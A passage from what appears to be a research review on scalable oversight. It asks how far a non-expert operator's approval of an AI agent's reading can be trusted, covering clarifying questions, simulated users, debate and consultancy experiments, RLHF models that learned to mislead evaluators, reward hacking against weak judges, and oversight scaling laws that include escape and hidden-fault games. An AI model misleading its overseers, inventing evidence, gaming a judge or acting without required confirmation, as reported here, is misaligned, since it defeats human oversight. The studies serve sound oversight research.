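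Questioning the user still helped. A small agent completed 17.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks when it could neither question the user nor consult the verifier, 22.9 per cent when it could only consult the verifier, 25.2 per cent when it could only question the user, and 28.2 per cent when it could do both.

### Wishes that have not formed yet

Asking a user what she wants cannot reveal a preference she has not yet formed. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay in a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone she means. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several more attempts that she wants a restrained but still personally revealing essay.

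The simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". It can state only the wishes it has discovered. It discovers a more specific one when the assistant names it or produces a draft that satisfies it, and near misses can also help. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help if the user has not yet thought of cats.

Kim and colleagues instructed two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, to help users discover what they want. The Llama model mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent. The Qwen model offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. Further training on conversations with the simulated user improved discovery by about 10 per cent over the best alternative. In a study with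 75 people, users of the trained model were more satisfied and spent less time.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), nine programmers also said that a coding assistant's questions had raised considerations they had not thought of, and one said they would have missed at least five of their decisions without the questions.

An agent that helps a user form a wish can also influence what she wishes for. Kim and colleagues assume that the user is already disposed towards everything in her tree, so the assistant can only uncover wishes. They acknowledge that a person who starts with no direction may form all her wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence. They also assume that users don't change their minds. The solvent maker might come to care more about cost or speed depending on which her agent described first, and her agreement would then be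 weaker evidence of what she wanted than it appears.

### Measuring what a question adds

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions by rewarding it for the information in the answers. The reward is

log P(goal | conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal | conversation),

averaged over the words of the goal. The goal is what the user really wants, which the researchers know, and the model being trained supplies the probabilities.

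In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay the difference with a gift card. The agent already knows which trainers she wants, so asking her to confirm them gains nothing. She says yes, and the reward is −0.05. If the agent instead asks how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card number, and the reward is 0.65. If the agent had the wrong size, asking her to confirm the trainers could have earned a positive reward, because she would have corrected the size.

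The questions a model learns to ask depend heavily on how the simulated user responds during training. In preliminary runs, for which Deng and colleagues give no figures, a cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of the hidden goal when the model asked whether there was any additional information. The model soon asked little else. This earned high rewards but failed in harder cases that required precise questions. Deng and colleagues then trained the model with a stricter simulated user, which answered "No, that's all" whenever a question was vague.

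Adding the trained questioner raised the average success rate of five agents on the same shop and airline tasks from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. For one small agent, the rate rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent. This agent still completed only 18 per cent of the tasks when the simulated user told it everything she wanted at the start, so most of its failures were not caused by unstated wishes. In one case, the agent upgraded a customer's flight before asking what her budget covered or getting the confirmation that the airline's policy required, though the price turned out to be acceptable.

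More capable agents made better use of the answers. The gain was largest, 6.4 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two strongest agents in the test. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question users before an agent starts a long piece of online research, and they also report that clarification helps more when the research agent is more capable. This makes sense when the questions are about what the user wants, because a better agent can do more with a correct answer, and the user knows what she wants equally well whichever agent she is using. It does not follow that her approval of the agent's reading of material she cannot verify also becomes more valuable.

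### What simulated users get wrong

Researchers use simulated users because training takes thousands of conversations, but simulated users differ from people in important ways. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people, and were about twice as likely to say things like "please" and "thank you".

Simulators also differ from people in the preferences they express and the answers they accept. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections of coding agents with 357 corrections by five AI researchers. The simulator recovered the preference behind the human correction in 66.8 per cent of cases. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people and a simulated user judged an assistant's last answer in each of 89 conversations. The simulated user accepted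 64 of the 74 answers that satisfied people, and 7 of the 15 that did not. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 as evidence that a person would be satisfied, although the 15 answers that people rejected are too few for a precise estimate.

The simulator in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* gave the same answer as human annotators 67.7 per cent of the time. The annotators, who worked from the same hidden documents, agreed with one another 72.2 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested the simulator only on questions where the annotators agreed. It therefore departed from a shared human answer about a third of the time. The researchers had also tried Claude and GPT-5 in the role, but neither could play a non-expert who says "don't care" or "don't know". This is a serious drawback when simulating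 the solvent maker, because her main difficulty is a lack of knowledge.

Training an assistant on simulated users can also benefit real ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained an assistant to recover them by asking questions. With a patient simulated user, the share of details recovered rose from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Training made almost no difference when the assistant could not ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people, who looked at a picture and answered questions so that the assistant could recreate it. The trained version produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time.

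### Whether users notice a wrong reading

Most of these experiments score how well an agent recovers a known answer key from a user who holds it.

| Experiment | Who answered the agent | Where the answer key came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* | A model, and one person | Documents based on existing websites |
| Tang and colleagues | Models, and 19 people | Notes by the designers of the tasks |
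| Kim and colleagues | A model | Wishes inferred from existing texts and drawings |
| Deng and colleagues | A model | Goals set by a benchmark |
| Luo and colleagues | A model | Research requests and the criteria for grading reports |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | A model, and 76 people | Descriptions of photographs, or the photographs themselves |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Nobody | Requirements that reviewers agreed on |

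These designs work well for testing whether an agent has learned what a user wants. If it recovers most of the key, it has learned most of what the user could have told it. But if a researcher tested the solvent maker's agent this way, the key would record that she wants the cheapest lawful route and employs 40 people. An agent that recovered both facts would get full marks even if it had misread the exemption, because the key would leave out the exemption, which she could not have told it about.

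Closed questions can even hide such a mistake, because the agent bases the options on its own reading. If it wrongly believes that the exemption applies, it may ask her to choose between a cheap route under the exemption and a full registration that takes a year. She can report her priorities honestly and accurately and still pick a route that the regulation does not allow. Her answer would then look like a considered decision rather than a simple yes.

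None of these experiments measures how often users object when deliberately given a wrong reading of material they cannot judge. Pranav M R and colleagues' participants never saw the description the assistant had composed, so they could not correct it. In the comparison of people and a simulated user, the people judged whether an answer was satisfactory, and they might well have been satisfied with a confident misreading.

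Ask2Decide comes closest. Its agent often submitted plans that would not work, and participants had to accept or reject them. However, the app could show participants a check of each plan against the true conditions. Tang and colleagues included this check because participants were standing in for experts, who would have spotted the problems themselves. A rejection therefore does not show that the participant noticed the error.

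If the researchers hid that check, they could count how often people accept workable plans and how often they accept unworkable ones, which would give the likelihood ratio of a yes. Even then, most of the errors would conflict with notes the participants had in front of them. To test a reading, the researchers would have to make the agent err in using the records, for instance by misreading a table of driving times, and ensure that the participants knew no more about the records than the solvent maker knows about her regulation.

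## Experiments with judges who cannot check the answer

A researcher can measure how reliable the solvent maker's confirmation is by putting a judge in her position. The judge gets an adviser who has read a text that the judge has not. The adviser is sometimes wrong, and the researcher, who has the right answers, counts how often the judge accepts a wrong one.

### The hidden-passage design

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, most of them science fiction. Bowman and colleagues took one of their two tasks from it. Readers with no time limit determined the right answers. The judge either never sees the story or has too little time to read it, while the adviser can consult all of it. Researchers often cut each question to two options, the right answer and a wrong one that tempted other readers. General knowledge helps judges little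 because the stories are invented. In one experiment, judges started 91 per cent of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

The judges in this design lack access and time, as the owner does, but they don't share her lack of skill, because anyone who can understand a story can understand a quotation from it.

### Quotations and arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer and to pick up to three short supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. About half the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the workers were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the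 quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with both the quotations and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

Workers were also about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation in its favour. An adviser could therefore gain support just by quoting more.

The same team then tested whether a reply to each argument would help. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge could not confirm this from the quotations.

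In this second experiment, from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used the 16 best judges from a pilot. The judges had five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. The table shows their final judgements under two payment schemes, one of which made it worth answering only when they were at least 75 per cent sure.

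| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Arguments and replies added, answer if 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, answer if 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Arguments and replies added, answer if 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again made no reliable difference. Paying judges to hold back reduced both their wrong answers and their right ones. In both experiments the judges could not question the writers, but they could search the story themselves, which left less for the arguments to add.

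### One expert or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, removed both limits. The judge never saw the story but could question two debaters who had read it. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

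The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned this expert the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the expert.

| Who advised the judge | Sessions | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|
| Two people on opposite sides | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 on opposite sides | 87 | 78% |
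| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The best possible score was probably about 92.5 per cent, because some of the questions were arguable.

Consultants who were assigned the wrong answer, and had no opponent to contradict them, deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. This happened even though consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, an average of 5.8 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent cannot refute it.

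Adding a second copy of GPT-4 as an opponent made no detectable difference. The model often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a lone GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognise, which would leave an opponent little to expose.

Judges still made errors in the debates between people. In 46 per cent of these errors, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in a third, the judge had ended the debate after one round or just after changing her mind, before anyone could respond. Judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time.

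The experiment shows that judges do better when an expert faces an opponent than when they hear a lone expert who lies half the time. No group of judges saw only the quotations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 84 per cent came from the arguments.

### Debates about science and medicine

Later experiments used stronger models and questions about the real world, on which judges may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. Among people who started with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. It also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

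In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

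Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After a consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within what chance could produce. The researchers also tested whether a debate on one point would correct beliefs about a related one. Accuracy on the related point rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which they count as a benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

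People moved toward the truth, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. The debaters argued from what the model knew, with no hidden text to quote, so the judge saw no certified quotations. The topics, the people and the length of the debates also differed from those in the story experiment, so the lack of quotations may not explain the whole drop from 84 per cent.

### Questioning a single model

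Most operators have one agent and no second agent to argue against it. Bowman and colleagues let people question a single chatbot however they liked, both on exam questions and on questions about the stories. Each question had four options.

| | Specialist exam questions | Stories, with five minutes to look |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
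| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People who used the model did better than people or the model alone. On the stories, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer, then look for it in the text. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive word to search for, such as "Jupiter". On the exam questions, participants checked whether the model's answers were consistent by asking about each option separately and clearing its memory in between.

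*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes such conversations using two rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Searching for a quotation is easy to do correctly, since almost anyone can match words on a page, but it is less good at catching false claims, because a genuine quotation may not support the claim.

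The experiment was small, and parts of its design favoured the method. Five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for being too good without help. The rest were shown the correct answer after every question, which an operator is not. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, somewhat more than their accuracy justified, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

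*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors, re-examines the conversations and offers a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In the original data, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had improved participants' answers, one might have expected longer conversations to lead to right answers more often.

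This is not conclusive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. But deference alone could explain the assisted participants' scores. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57 per cent, as the unaided participants did. If she lets a model that is right 57 per cent of the time answer the questions she does not know, she will score about 76 per cent without checking anything, which is close to the assisted participants' 75.4 per cent.

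The same calculation for the stories gives 72 per cent, a little less than the participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the length of a conversation and its result on the stories. Participants could look things up in a text, so some of the gain may have come from real checking.

An operator can legitimately fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but doing so doesn't protect her from the model's errors on points she knows nothing about.

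### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and their instructions included the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. The researchers had asked the model each question beforehand and arranged for its answer to be right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

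The participants' accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 per cent, but the model alone would have scored 75 per cent. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, and it rose less when that answer was wrong. Their questions therefore helped somewhat, but not enough to offset the right answers they rejected.

Each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants still got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one. In another 40, the participant had found a contradiction, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both, so careful questioning caught about a fifth of the model's errors. The other 12 were mostly slips or cases in which the conversation had yielded nothing useful.

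Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, which was 73 per cent compared with 69 for the others. But they followed the model less and were right more often when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made participants' probability estimates less accurate, because trusting a model that is right three times out of four works well on average. An operator who cares mostly about the cases where the model is wrong may still prefer to see both arguments.

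For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who had more time than the people in the first study and could use the internet. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. The freelancers read a written answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", where the options differed in a single word. Half the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research, such as what exactly that word meant.

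The suggestions did not help. Freelancers who received them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, freelancers in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. If the solvent maker searched online and found that small firms do have an exemption, she might likewise feel she had verified the agent's reading, though the agent's mistake was about solvents.

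Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73 per cent of the time. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the model's answer, while the worst two scored 50 and 58. The group is too small to show that people should research first and read the agent's answer afterwards, but the result is a good reason to test that order.

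### Training a model on evaluators' approval

The model in those studies did not adapt to the people judging it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewarding a model during training for answers that people are likely to approve. They trained a small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the QuALITY questions, they tried one reward based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another based on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests, similar to those that human evaluators tended to write.

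The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes with the story, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows their results before and after the training.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
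| Stories, reward from chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as long on the stories as before and slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazy. One trained model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet pass every test an evaluator had written.

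The cause is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The evaluators did approve more wrong outputs from these models, but that is not good evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect.

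Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence for it. After such training, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. On a test set called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. The experiment measured misleading language rather than how often people accepted a wrong answer, so it does not replace the disputed figures.

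### What the judges' agreement was worth

Several of these experiments provide enough data to estimate the likelihood ratio of a yes. In a debate, one side is always right, so a judge who is right 84 per cent of the time accepts the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and the wrong one in 16 per cent. For the lone human expert, the 88 per cent in the table follows from the overall accuracy of 74 per cent. The figures for GPT-3.5 come from the 72 errors that participants avoided, and count undecided participants as accepting the error.

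| Who advised the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, with a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Two copies of GPT-4, with a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 22% | 3.5 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, without a text (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| One person, with a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 40% | 2.2 |
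| One copy of GPT-4, with a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 5.7 |
| One copy of GPT-3.5, on law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | about 82% | about 63% | 1.3 |

The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 arguing alone would be about 1, because it argued for true and false statements equally often and the judges were right about half the time.

The high figure for a lone GPT-4 is a misleading guide to ordinary use. The researchers had instructed it to defend an answer whether or not it was right, and judges could notice when its arguments were strained. An agent that has honestly misread a regulation gives no such sign, because it is not arguing against its own reading. GPT-3.5 gave the answer it preferred, so the last row is the closest to the solvent maker's position, although the model is very old.

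If an operator's agent reads material correctly 90 per cent of the time, a yes from her with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises the probability that a given reading is right to about 92 per cent. A ratio of 5.3 would raise it to about 98 per cent, but for that she would need a capable opponent for the agent, quotations she could trust and a text she could understand once she saw it.

### From two answers to a whole reading

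Even the low ratios come from an easier task than the solvent maker's. The researchers had already identified the issue that decided the question, and they gave the judge two answers, one of them correct. In debates, they also had someone defend the correct answer. When the solvent maker's agent tells her that the exemption covers her, she has to think of the alternative herself. The exemption may cover the product but not the way she ships it, a possibility neither she nor the agent has considered.

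A reading of a long document also contains many points. If it depended on ten separate disputes, an operator who settled each one correctly 84 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 17 per cent of the time, assuming her errors were independent.

Some points also have no clear answer. Bowman and colleagues' participants found their model more useful for facts than for interpretation, where it tended to invent things or rely on slight hints in the text. Even on QuALITY questions where every careful reader had agreed, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable 10 per cent of the time. Their judges had to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, just as the solvent maker has to predict what an inspector will decide.

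## How oversight results change as the capability gap widens

A likelihood ratio measured with one adviser and one group of judges doesn't show whether the solvent maker's yes will be stronger or weaker evidence that her agent is right once she switches to a better one. To find that out, researchers have to vary the strength of the adviser, the judge or both. Most have used AI models as judges because models come in many sizes and cost less than people.

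A better agent can make the operator safer even as her confirmation stops being a useful check. Suppose her present agent reads correctly 90 per cent of the time, and she is three times as likely to approve a correct reading as an incorrect one. Approved readings are then right about 96 per cent of the time. A new agent is right 99 per cent of the time, but its few mistakes are so subtle that she is as likely to approve them as its correct readings. Approved readings are now right 99 per cent of the time, but her approval adds nothing to that accuracy. A study that reports only how often the final verdict is right can miss that her confirmation no longer helps.

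### More persuasive advisers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the adviser and hid the story from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They used several models as advisers, all now old, and made them more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument, from which another model picked the most convincing.

The effect of persuasiveness depended on whether the adviser had an opponent. In debates, the judge was right more often as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancies, where a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judge was right less often as the adviser became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more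 room to improve at defending wrong ones.

People also judged some of these exchanges. They were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy, compared with 60 per cent without help. But they saw only the strongest advisers, so the evidence for both trends comes from AI judges.

### Advisers who choose their own side

The solvent maker has a single adviser, whose position is not assigned at random. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested advisers that argued for the answer they preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the advice, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The nine tasks included some in which a text was hidden from the judge and others, such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge saw everything the adviser saw.

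The lone adviser picked the right answer in 88 per cent of questions with a hidden text and 84 per cent of text questions without one. The judges were about as convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

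Judges also caught fewer mistakes when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an adviser makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, which are hard for the judge too. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overstate how many of an agent's real misreadings an operator would catch.

Debate did not become steadily more or less useful as the capability gap widened. On the tasks without a hidden text, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than when it answered alone, GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse. Debate seems to need a judge that is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them.

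### Newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates what a judge needs for debate to help. An adviser solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, which was the same model as the adviser, could agree or object. The judge saw the whole problem. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

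| Adviser and judge | Adviser alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |

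The gap between adviser and judge is almost the same in the first two rows, but the critic helped only in the first, where the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. It also helped across the widest gap. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its objection instead of just reporting it. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, and in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the solvent maker can look up page 612 if a critic points to it, and that may matter more than how far her general knowledge of regulation lags behind the agent's.

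*FormalJudge* (2026) found a clearer trend with size. It paired four sizes of judge with four sizes of agent and asked the judges to spot deception in records of the agents' work. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones.

It is also unclear whether a small model can stand in for a human judge. Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When AI judges were shown the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The human judges improved even though they, like Gemma, were far less capable than the debaters.

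The gap can also widen during training, when the agent improves and its judge stays the same. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned what the judge would wrongly accept. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for it. The researchers had to limit the critic's objections to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length.

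*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two advisers with different answers can change their minds. They look for the point that causes their disagreement and try to settle it, and the judge sees the result. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent after a standard debate. The paper also proves that the method does better than debate if the judge is weak enough and the advisers' confidence matches their accuracy.

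Their model assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, so in those cases the result depends almost entirely on the advisers. The method can give the solvent maker better readings, but her yes to an agreed reading has a ratio of about 1. It also does nothing about dishonest advisers, whom the researchers leave out.

### Fitting a curve to the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often oversight succeeds at a given capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat the overseer. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each role, since a model that is good at deceiving may be poor at detecting deception.

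The ratings use the Elo system from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((overseen system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent of the time when the system it oversees is 200 points ahead, and about 9 per cent of the time, or 1 ÷ (1 + 10), when that system is 400 points ahead.

These points measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability g in three stages:

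- below a threshold g₁, the model cannot play and its game rating stays at a minimum;
- between g₁ and g₂, the game rating is the minimum + α × (g − g₁);
- above g₂, the model has mastered the game and its rating stays at a maximum.

The slope α is the number of game-rating points a model gains per point of general ability. A toddler is below g₁ at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses are above g₂. The three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, the researchers fitted a straight line where the data showed no plateau.

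| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen system's rating | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden culprit in a party game | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Spotting a fault hidden in a program | Rises | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape from supervision | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

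Debate looks much the best, but a judge guessing at random would score 50 per cent. The way its results change with capability is more encouraging. Stronger judges scored higher, and stronger debaters did not fool the judge more often, presumably because the honest debater improved too. In the programming game, stronger models gained mainly because they more often produced a fault that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault when it came from a stronger model.

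The percentages in the last column assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The percentages also assume that the overseer can split the task into the best number of smaller steps.

### Supervising in several smaller steps

Engels and colleagues call this splitting *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If that model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If both roles gain one point of game rating per point of general ability, the chance that n steps all succeed is

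(1 + 10^((G ÷ n − a) ÷ 400))^(−n),

where G is the whole gap in general ability and a is the overseer's head start, meaning how far its game rating exceeds the overseen system's when the two are equally able. The table uses a gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | Head start of 600 points | No head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

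Smaller steps help if detecting a problem is much easier than hiding one. Otherwise, each step adds another chance to fail, and its benefit is too small to make up for that risk.

The solvent maker would first have to check a model only slightly better than she is at reading regulations. If she cannot do that, the chain cannot start. The formula also treats the steps as independent, which would be wrong if every model in the chain missed the same cross-reference on page 612.

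### Whether an AI judge shares the agent's mistakes

The operator could instead ask a second model to confirm the agent's reading. That model would have the skill she lacks, but its agreement is weak evidence if it tends to misread the same clauses as the agent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

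similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

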